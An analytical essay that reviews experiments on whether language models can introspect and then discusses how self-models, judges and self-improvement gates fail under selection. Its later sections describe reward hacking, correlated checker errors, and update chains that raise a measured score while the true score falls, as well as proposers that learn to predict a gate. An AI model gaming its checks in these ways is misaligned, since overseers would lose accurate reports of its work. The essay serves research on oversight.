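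It is less clear what "the same evidence" should include. An observer who can run the model without limit can find out how it answers any question by asking it. Song and colleagues therefore limit the observer's computation. They define a model as introspecting if its report is more reliable than any a third party could produce with the same amount of computation or less. Others give the observer only the text of a conversation, or train a second model on records of the first one's behaviour, so a report can pass one of these tests and fail another.

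Song and colleagues tried out their definition of introspection on sampling temperature. A language model computes a probability for every next token, and a separate step picks one. At temperature 0 this step always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks improbable ones more often. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had earlier asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then report whether its temperature was high or low. The model seemed able to do this, and they counted it as a lightweight form of introspection.

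Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Each prompt asked for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and some prompts specified that it be factual or "crazy". The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the true temperature. In a second experiment, the models also judged each other's sentences. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

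A likely reason for this failure is that the network never receives the setting, which takes effect only after the network has computed its probabilities. None of the impossibility theorems explains the failure, since a single setting takes very little memory to represent. A model could still infer something about the setting by detecting tokens in its sentence to which it had assigned low probability, but these models apparently didn't.

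### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its completion would be if it had to complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". Asking for one property of the answer stops the model from just answering the original question. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original question in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction.

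Models did badly at first. GPT-4o was right 32.6 per cent of the time, roughly what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained it further (fine-tuned it) on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers about itself. Its accuracy rose to 49.4 per cent on sets of questions it had not seen in training.

To find out whether this knowledge came from inside the model, they trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5 per cent accuracy, but GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from general ability. Even with more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy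 levelled off at about 35 per cent.

The trained models could also partly predict how their answers varied. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. If asked for the second letter of its answer, it should say "a" 70 per cent of the time. On this kind of task, self-prediction training reduced Llama's average error from 23.0 to 8.7, while GPT-4o's error was still 21.3 after training on the same facts about Llama. The training examples gave only the most likely answers, so Llama can't have learned the proportions from them.

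Perhaps these results only show that similar models predict each other better, since any model resembles itself more than it resembles another. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise this objection to Binder and colleagues. A fairer comparison for Llama would be a model that differs from it only in the random numbers its training started from.

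Their own experiments included such twins among 21 open models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and measured each model's preference both by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two sentences and by asking it questions such as which was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than its twin's.

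The researchers found no such effect. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models slightly better than those of dissimilar ones, but after allowing for similarity, they matched the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. Even the match between a model's answers and its own probabilities was weak, with a correlation of at most 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An experiment on choosing the next word in a text gave the same result.

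Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their result does not refute that of Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-prediction before fine-tuning. One of Binder's experiments also partly addresses the objection about similarity. After GPT-4o had learned to predict itself, the researchers changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent of the time. The predictions therefore fit the new version better, even though the old version was very similar to it.

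Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out its answer internally, such as "Fuji", and then reads off the "u". The model would then be simulating itself on a very small scale. This would also explain why self-prediction failed for longer answers. Even trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable.

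The argument that predicting a system takes as much computation as running it is relevant to these experiments. Writing a 200-token review takes 200 passes through the network. A model that has to predict something about the review immediately gets only one pass, so it can't simulate the whole process. But it doesn't need every word to predict whether the review will be favorable. As with the coarse-grained automata, there may be a shortcut to this one feature that the models have not learned. The diagonal argument doesn't apply to these experiments, because the model makes its prediction in one conversation and gives its answer in another, so the answer can't depend on the prediction.

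Models don't always need inside information to predict their own behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5 per cent of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting how a model's behaviour would differ under changed conditions. Training made Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B much better at predicting themselves on new material, but models trained on each other's behaviour did equally well. Someone who wants to predict when a model will give in to pressure can therefore train another model to do it.

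In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested ten models without fine-tuning them. In one task, a model had to predict a specified word from the first ten in its own response, and scores ranged from 38 to 60 per cent. In another, it saw one of its own responses and had to pick which of five similarly worded questions had produced it. Scores ranged from 36 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 20. Across all the tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, a difference that chance alone would produce about 2 per cent of the time. But the comparison included no near twins, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

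Naphade and colleagues' most striking result concerns GPT 5.2 and ethical dilemmas. They asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were much closer to its considered choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. They conclude that models have access to their own long-term behaviour. However, asking for a prediction may simply make a model consider the dilemma more carefully, which would bring its answer closer to its considered choice without requiring any self-knowledge. Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives some support to this explanation. The model spread its attention more widely over the text when asked for a prediction, and they conjecture that this leads to a broader analysis.

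### Reporting what drives a choice

Testing whether a model can give its real reasons is difficult because researchers don't usually know what those reasons are. In 2025 Dillon Plunkett and three colleagues avoided this problem by planting the reasons. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is sceptical about most claims of introspection but calls their result the most carefully controlled positive one so far.

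Plunkett and his colleagues invented 100 people, each choosing between options of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. Each option had five numerical features, and each person had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. One buyer might care greatly about floor area and slightly dislike high ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices based on these weights, but never showed them the weights themselves. Tests on new choices confirmed that the models had learned to choose according to the weights.

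GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were asked in separate conversations how heavily they weighted each feature. Their reported weights correlated with the weights that drove their choices at 0.54 and 0.50 respectively. For GPT-4o, the reports therefore account for about 29 per cent of the variation in the real weights (0.54 squared). Such a report is a useful hint, but it is too imprecise to rely on for a single feature.

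Further training on examples of accurate self-reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 on kinds of choice that the examples did not cover. The models also became better at reporting weights that nobody had planted, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

The models can't have guessed the planted weights from common sense, because the weights were random. When the original models, without the fine-tuning, tried to guess them, their guesses had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the actual weights. An observer who saw only the conversation containing the report would also have no basis for guessing. But an observer who watched the model make many choices could calculate the weights, which is how Plunkett and his colleagues measured them. Whether the models had privileged access therefore depends on which observer we compare them with.

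It is also unclear what the models' reports were based on. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "this buyer cares about floor area" along with the habit of choosing large flats, and the reports may have come from the fact rather than the habit. This makes no difference to a user as long as the two agree, but later training could change the habit without changing the stored fact. None of the impossibility theorems limits this kind of report, which consists of five numbers about choices made in other conversations.

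*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests how much a model's explanations of its own behaviour help a second model predict that behaviour. It compares them with explanations from outside models that see only the first model's inputs and outputs. The models' own explanations helped more in every family tested, even when the outside explainers were stronger. Some of this advantage could come from models having access to their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing first, showed it too. The outside explainers all came from different families than the models they explained, so the experiment doesn't show whether a nearly identical model could have explained the behaviour equally well.

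### A wrong account of a correct sum

When Claude added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the one, but Anthropic's researchers found that it had combined an estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. If the estimate placed the sum from 88 to 97, the answer had to be 95, the only number in that range ending in 5, so there was no need to carry anything.

These methods go wrong in different ways. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A system that combines an estimate with a last digit would also get 85 if its estimate were somewhat too low, but 105 if it were too high. It could even be off by ten on 31 + 42, which requires no carrying. Anyone who believed Claude's explanation would therefore predict its errors incorrectly.

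The explanation also contains no information specific to Claude, since any model trained on school textbooks could give the same one if we asked it how Claude adds.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) requires a self-report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that the report would be different if the internal state were different. A model that has read about Anthropic's finding might describe the two computations correctly without detecting anything about itself, and would still describe them if it did addition another way. Lindsey also requires that the model doesn't work out its state from its own output, and that it recognises the state internally before putting it into words.

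No theorem prevents a model from giving a correct and grounded account of how it adds numbers. The method takes two sentences to describe, and describing it doesn't change it. Models probably lacked training that rewarded such accounts, and researchers have begun to supply it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* describes models fine-tuned to report on their internal features and on what causes what inside them. These models explained their own computations better than other models could.

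Singh and colleagues think this advantage comes from the architecture, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while another model has to learn to translate them. This is a good reason not to compare such reports with human introspection. It matters less to an engineer, who can use the better explanation either way.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) likewise finds that fine-tuning can teach models to report simple internal signals, in a setting where researchers can check that the report depends on the signal. Such checks are necessary because a system can pass standard tests of describing a model's internal states without any access to those states, according to evidence cited by Barez and colleagues.

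### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a self-report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it modifies from layer to layer. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The remaining pattern roughly represents the concept of dust. Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its network and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, Lindsey added the dust pattern to Claude's activations while it answered.

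A trial counted as a success only if Claude said it noticed something, correctly identified the concept, and did so before otherwise mentioning the concept. The last condition prevented it from finding the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with the injection at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any other released version of Claude in the study reported an injection.

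The model failed in most trials. After "ocean" was injected, for example, it denied noticing any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Stronger injections could make it talk about nothing but the concept, or produce nonsense. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

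Lindsey ruled out the possibility that the injections made Claude more inclined to say yes to anything. The same injections didn't produce more yes answers to unrelated questions whose right answer was no. But Singh and colleagues point to another explanation. In the original experiment, something odd happened to the model only in trials with an injection, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would have done just as well as one that could tell that someone had altered its activations.

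The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations unchanged. They couldn't test the versions of Claude that Lindsey used, so they ran the experiment on open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But both models also often reported an injection when the researchers had changed only the prompt. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" to the possible answers, neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection.

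Claude also named the concept, which it couldn't have done from a general sense that something was odd. However, the injected pattern itself makes Claude more likely to produce the word for that concept. Once Claude has said that it notices a thought, the pattern may supply the name without any further self-knowledge.

Singh and colleagues add that a simple rule could detect injections reliably by reporting one whenever activations became unusually large. They don't consider this introspection, because nothing in the system would represent its activations as its own. The rule would still be a useful alarm if nothing else set it off. Fine-tuning can make detection far more reliable. Singh and colleagues report that a version of Qwen2.5-32B that other researchers trained to detect injections caught 95.5 per cent of them with no false alarms.

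Another of Lindsey's experiments shows Claude using information about its past state. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the point where the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. This suggests that Claude checks what it was preparing to say, which an observer reading the conversation can't do. It also means that anyone who can alter the activations can give Claude a false belief about its own intentions.

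The counting argument that no system can distinguish all its own states does not limit these abilities. Lindsey used 50 concepts in the main experiment, and recording which one is present takes less than six bits.

### Changing an internal state on purpose

A model with good access to its activations might also be able to control them. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, adapted a method from brain research in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score, without knowing what it measures. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score. A small classifier calculated the score from how strongly the model's activations represented the sentence as positive, morally acceptable or true. Since the words stayed the same, the model could raise the score only by changing its activations.

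After 50 rounds, Aoki and colleagues compared models given higher scores for more positive activations with models given higher scores for more negative ones. They also checked whether the models' descriptions of the sentence had shifted. Across four open models, three sets of sentences, five layers and both measures, the expected difference was statistically significant in 45 of 120 cases. All the effects were small, and more than half of the significant ones came from one set of sentences. In the example they show in detail, activations became more positive over the rounds regardless of which direction earned higher scores, and even when the scores were random.

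This is weak evidence of control. Aoki and colleagues note that failing such a test does not show that a model lacks the ability. The models had to discover both what the score measured and how to change it, and a model that failed at the first task could still be capable of the second.

### Ability, training and theoretical limits

Trained models can predict simple properties of their short answers and describe some of their own preferences, though with many errors. The best models can sometimes detect that something has disturbed their activations. There is less evidence that models can explain how they compute an answer. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. Zhang and colleagues call something similar quasi-introspection.

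General ability seems to help, but not consistently. GPT-3.5 had almost no advantage in predicting itself, while GPT-4o had a large one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in Lindsey's study, were the best at detecting injections, but among the other models capability was not strongly related to success. In the tests by Naphade and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B predicted its own words better than the newer Gemini 3 Flash, by 60 per cent to 43. The grammar experiments found no sign of introspection, even in the largest models.

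What a model can report about itself also depends on how developers train it after its initial training on text. Models that had received only the initial training raised false alarms in Lindsey's test at least as often as they correctly identified injections. Training aimed directly at self-reports has produced the largest improvements, from 33 to 49 per cent in GPT-4o's predictions and from 0.54 to 0.74 in its reported weights. But what a model learns this way may be narrow. The models Binder and colleagues trained didn't improve consistently on a broader test of what they knew about themselves and their situation. Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so current models may do better.

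When training improves a self-report this much, a theoretical limit can't have caused the earlier errors. The reported weights are the clearest case, because the models improved even on preferences that nobody had planted. Models probably fail to report temperature because they lack the information, and probably give a false account of the sum because they lack the training. Only the failure to predict long answers resembles a theoretical limit, and that limit rules out only exact simulation in a single pass. It still allows a good guess about whether a review will be favourable. Researchers could test this by training models extensively to predict such broad features. If the models still did no better than naming the most common answer, the argument from the amount of computation required would look more relevant to them than it does now.

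We could easily make a model fail in the way the diagonal argument describes by asking it to predict whether its next answer will be yes or no and then to give the other answer. If it followed the instruction, its prediction would be wrong, but we would learn nothing about how accurately it can describe itself in other respects. None of these experiments tests self-verification, because each covers only a sample of questions.

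## Whether the cases a self-model misses matter for safety

The experiments on language models measure how often a model correctly answers a sample of ordinary questions about itself. An agent may instead use its self-model to compare many possible actions and carry out the one that looks best. Errors that are rare among the actions it considers can then be common among the actions it chooses.

### The selection example

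Suppose an agent proposes several actions, its self-model rates how well each would turn out, and the agent takes the one with the highest rating. The self-model is right about 99 per cent of candidates but wrongly rates the other 1 per cent above all the rest. With N candidates, the agent avoids a misjudged action only if all N belong to the 99 per cent, so it takes a misjudged one with probability

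$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^N.$$

This is 1 per cent for a single candidate, about 10 per cent for 10 candidates and 63 per cent for 100.

The result depends mostly on which ratings are wrong and in which direction. If the mistaken ratings were no higher than the accurate ones, the agent would take a misjudged action 1 per cent of the time, however many candidates it compared. If the self-model only underrated actions, the agent would miss some good ones but would not take a bad one by mistake.

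The calculation also assumes the candidates are independent. If all 100 are small variations on one plan, the self-model will probably misjudge all of them or none, and the figure stays near 1 per cent. It also assumes a fixed error rate, but a longer search may reach stranger actions that the self-model misjudges more often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that selection can return only what the original model already produces, so its chance of finding a rare flaw depends on how often the model produces that flaw and on the number of tries. Training a model to get high ratings is riskier, because it can make the misjudged actions more frequent.

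Abstention reduces the problem. If the self-model returns "unknown" for nine in ten of the candidates it would have misjudged, and the agent discards them, the self-model still misjudges one candidate in 1,000. With 100 candidates, the agent then takes a misjudged action about 10 per cent of the time instead of 63 per cent. With 1,000 candidates, the figure is back to 63 per cent. A sound self-model would remove the problem, since its only mistakes would be failures to approve good actions.

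A second checker helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the self-model's. If it wrongly passes 1 per cent of the misjudged candidates, one candidate in 10,000 gets past both, and an agent with 100 candidates takes such an action about 1 per cent of the time. If the checker passes half of them because it makes many of the same mistakes, the agent takes such an action 39 per cent of the time.

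Language models that judge other models' work do make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong about 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. If ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges provide about as much evidence as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For this panel ρ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2.

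*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A near copy of an agent should therefore be less useful for checking its actions than a different model would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the mechanism, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same wrong answer itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. Spending limits and step counters don't share these errors because they don't make judgments.

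### When more searching makes choices worse

Whether real errors occur among the highest ratings is an empirical question. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies it in reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers. A self-model that rates an agent's own actions has the same role. The paper proves that if a scorer's defects affect only the top fraction δ of its ratings, the average loss from taking the best of N candidates is at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. With δ at 1 per cent, this is the formula from the selection example, so that example describes the worst case for such a defect.

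The harm from errors depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose every action has a true value between 0 and 10, the rating adds a random error, and some action gets a rating of 30. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, an error of 20 (a true value of 10) is about 22,000 times as likely as an error of 30 (a true value of 0). The rating is therefore strong evidence that the action's true value is near 10, and comparing more candidates keeps improving the agent's choices.

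If the likelihood of an error instead falls only with the square of its size, an error of 20 is little more than twice as likely as an error of 30. At still higher ratings, the corresponding errors become almost equally likely, so an extremely high rating is almost no evidence about the action. Picking the highest-rated of a huge number of candidates is then no better than picking at random.

Choosing the action with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random if the scorer is less accurate about bad actions than about good ones, because the largest overestimates then come from bad actions. This could easily happen with a self-model if the worst actions are also the least familiar.

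In practice, Gui and colleagues found that failures of this kind were rare on public sets of answers to problems in several subjects, and all of them occurred in code generation. They also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to mathematics problems. When the reward models were given the question, having more answers to choose from never made the results clearly worse. When one of them was given only the answers, it did best with 4 and was 6 percentage points less accurate with 256.

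These results are good evidence against the idea that selection always finds the errors, but only for the amounts of search tested. A defect in the top 0.01 per cent of ratings has little effect until the search includes about 10,000 candidates, so a test with 256 candidates would probably miss it.

An agent can also rely less on the single highest rating. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the tendency to pick overrated candidates the "winner's curse" and recommends spreading the choice over several highly rated ones. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on robot-control models with 75 candidates at a time and found a modest benefit. Combining several reward models also helps but does not eliminate the problem, according to research cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

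### Updates that depend on the checker

In these examples, the candidates don't depend on the checker. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers candidates that may. A program receives proposed updates to itself, and an automatic gate must accept or reject every one. An update is an improvement if its true score is higher than the current program's. In the simplest case, a program scores 1 if it prints 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise.

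Moser and colleagues' first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete. Suppose the current program scores 0. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on the update's own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. This update is good if rejected and bad if accepted, so the gate is wrong either way. They accept that the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, though their proof also produces a specific update that the gate gets wrong.

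The second theorem concerns an apparently easier task. A searcher receives the code of a proposer, a program that generates a list of updates, and has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Every searcher fails on some proposer. In the proof, the proposer lists one new update, followed by endless copies of the current program. The new update prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, so the searcher either picks an update that isn't an improvement or misses the only improvement on the list.

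Letting the gate use randomness doesn't avoid the first theorem. Suppose a gate could toss coins and be wrong about each update at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could then calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts, by going through every possible sequence of tosses, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would never be wrong, which contradicts the theorem. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to construct an update that the gate gets wrong, but such an update still exists.

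The first theorem and its randomised version show that a bad case exists, but they don't involve a proposer, and the case matters only if something finds it. The search theorem covers every possible proposer, including one designed around the searcher. A proposer that knew nothing about the gate couldn't construct a bad case on purpose. Real proposers fall between these two, because one that learns which of its updates get accepted gradually learns to predict the gate.

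The guarantees hold again if running time and the number of proposals are limited. Suppose the gate measures whether a program prints 1 within T steps, and considers a fixed number of proposals, each generated within a fixed time. For any proposer, it can then run all the proposals and return the first that scores higher than the current program. An update that ran the whole search inside itself would need more than T steps, so it would score 0.

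But the guarantee covers only the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. Take six tasks, and let the true score count all the tasks a program eventually gets right, while the measured score counts only those it gets right within the time limit:

| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
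|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After 2 updates | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one slow task and breaks another. The measured score includes the gain but not the loss, because the broken task was already too slow to count.

This result needs only a proposer that happens to offer these updates, even if it isn't hostile and there is no self-reference. It doesn't show that an ordinary proposer would offer them. However, an update that sped up one task without breaking anything would raise the measured score by the same amount as one of these updates, so the gate gives a proposer no reason to prefer the harmless one. Occasional re-testing with a longer time limit would expose the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposer adapted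 to the schedule of these tests.

### Whether a supervisor must be as general as what it supervises

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* argues that supervising an AI with a more capable one, as a fallback if no automatic gate is good enough, leads to an endless regress.

The paper starts from the theorem mentioned earlier, which it calls a trilemma: no method of certifying safety can be sound, complete and tractable for all highly expressive systems. Checking one system in one finite environment is possible in principle, but the computation is infeasible in the worst case. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 implies that no general procedure can check a system in every possible finite environment. The paper presents this as a reply to Melo and colleagues, but the trilemma allows methods that are sound and tractable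 without being complete, such as their plan to build systems from verified components.

According to the regress argument, a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises will miss some violations, so an adequate supervisor must be as general as the system. The supervisor's own future safety is then just as impossible to certify, so it needs a supervisor too, and any finite chain of supervisors ends with one that is uncertified.

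The argument that a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises is weak. The proof that a less general supervisor misses violations assumes that it examines only the system's behaviour on a limited set of inputs, where a change to the system can always affect its behaviour on some other input. A supervisor that reads the system's code doesn't have this limitation. For example, it can learn something about every possible map by reading the planner's counter, without testing any of them.

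The paper also treats a supervisor as a general intelligence if it can carry out any computation. By that standard, Rule 110 is a general intelligence. Amin's gate, by contrast, is a small program that could check proofs about far more capable programs.

Finally, the regress theorem assumes that every supervisor keeps modifying itself in ways that could make it unsafe. A supervisor with fixed code doesn't meet this condition, and the paper accepts that restricting the permitted changes avoids its theorem about self-modification. The planner could rewrite its search method any number of times and still be certain to stop, if it couldn't alter the counter.

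The regress is a more serious worry when nobody can express the safety requirement as a property of the code. To judge whether a plan will harm people, a supervisor may need to know much of what the planning system knows. Such a supervisor would probably be a capable learned system with its own errors, and the more of those errors it shared with the system it supervised, the less it would help. The paper concedes that whether a particular system fails is an empirical question that no general theorem can answer.

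An outside observer can also know things that a system cannot correctly report about itself. Wolpert's theorem on pairs of devices allows a supervisor to correctly predict a contrarian system, as long as the system doesn't learn the prediction in time to defy it. If their setups are independent, the system can't also infallibly predict the supervisor's verdicts. Under the theorem, two checkers can still examine the same bank transfer and compare their results afterwards, because neither has to predict the other's verdict. Wolpert's definition of inference also doesn't require an observer to be as complex as what it observes.

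### Whether safety requires prediction

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting a system's behaviour is a more basic problem than knowing its goals. Some people think that knowing the goals is enough to trust a system, just as Deep Blue's programmers could trust it to play to win without foreseeing its moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that nobody needs to predict every output, but they say someone has to predict whether the system's behaviour will tend to lead to acceptable outcomes. They argue that appealing to its goals assumes this problem has already been solved.

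If a goal is only a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, we can't know the goal before we know the behaviour. If the system learned its goal in training, we have to find out what it learned. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. When it later gets some red paint, it paints the floor, because it had actually learned to prefer red floors. Knowing the goal would solve the problem if designers had written it directly into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no prospect of doing this for the systems that developers now train.

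This is partly a dispute about words, because knowing that a system will pursue a certain goal already means predicting its behaviour in outline. The more important question is how anyone could learn the goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that this already requires predicting what the system will do. But if researchers could read a goal from a network's parameters, they could infer the behaviour from the goal. Nobody can yet do this reliably for large models, so for now Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that appealing to goals doesn't help much. Knowing the goal also wouldn't always be enough. The agent in the selection example may have exactly the right goal, but with 100 candidates it still takes a misjudged action 63 per cent of the time, because it is wrong about what its actions will lead to.

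They also argue that nobody can predict with certainty that a highly intelligent system will be safe. Their first premise is that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates. If a fairly simple algorithm could predict with certainty whether the system's decisions would be safe, the system could run that algorithm on itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such algorithm exists.

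The first premise is true only of detailed results. The planner has to search to determine which roads it will choose, but it is certain before the search that none of them will be closed. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that the planner is too simple to count as deliberating, but they would then have to explain why no limit of this kind could apply to a system that does deliberate.

They concede that their argument doesn't work for probabilities, since a person can be fairly sure they won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it. They would still want proven error margins but doubt that anyone can provide them, partly because of the good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that a controller must be about as complex as the system it controls. But as we have seen, a controller only needs to distinguish states that require different responses.

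Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, base safety on prediction in another way. They warn that training a system to achieve results can give it goals nobody specified, and they present a formal argument for the safety of a system that only makes honest predictions and has no stake in what happens. But if people used such a predictor to choose among very large numbers of actions, they could still tend to pick the ones it had overrated.

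### Managing risk instead

Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible situation. Haider argues that this is impossible for a superintelligent system, so people should accept methods with a small error rate and spend their resources on detecting and correcting unexpected behaviour. Examples include monitoring systems as they run and having people review important decisions.

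This is sensible advice, but some of Haider's arguments for it are poor. One is that no machine can consistently carry out the order "Disobey this order", which is true but doesn't affect its ability to obey other orders. Another relies on a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether that program will harm people. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by a parallel proof, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet people still build reliable calculators.

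Managing risk also requires an accurate error rate, and selection can make the rate in use much higher than the rate in tests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and its self-model and a second checker together let through one misjudged candidate in 10,000. If the agent considers one candidate per decision, it will make about one bad decision every ten days. If it picks the top-rated of 100 candidates each time, and the misjudged ones get the highest ratings, it will make about ten bad decisions a day. This might be tolerable for delivery routes, but not for irreversible actions.

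### What evidence would settle the question

The most direct test would measure how often a self-model is wrong about the actions an agent actually chooses, and how this changes as the agent compares more candidates. If the error rate stayed about the same, the missed cases would probably be rare and unimportant for that agent. If it rose as it does in the selection example, this would show that selection was favoring the missed cases. The test would need at least as many candidates as the agent compares in use, and a way to establish the true outcomes without the self-model.

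Training could still make the misjudged actions more common, so its effect needs a separate test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and reward only one for reporting that its actions are safe. They could then compare how often each copy failed to report harmful actions and harmless ones. If the rewarded copy missed many more of the harmful ones, this would be strong evidence that training can select for dangerous gaps in a self-model.

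For systems that repeatedly improve themselves, researchers could keep every accepted version and later rescore them all with much longer time limits and human judges. If the later versions were still better, Moser and colleagues' chain of harmful updates would look rare. If they were often worse, despite their rising measured scores, developers would have good reason not to rely on the gate.
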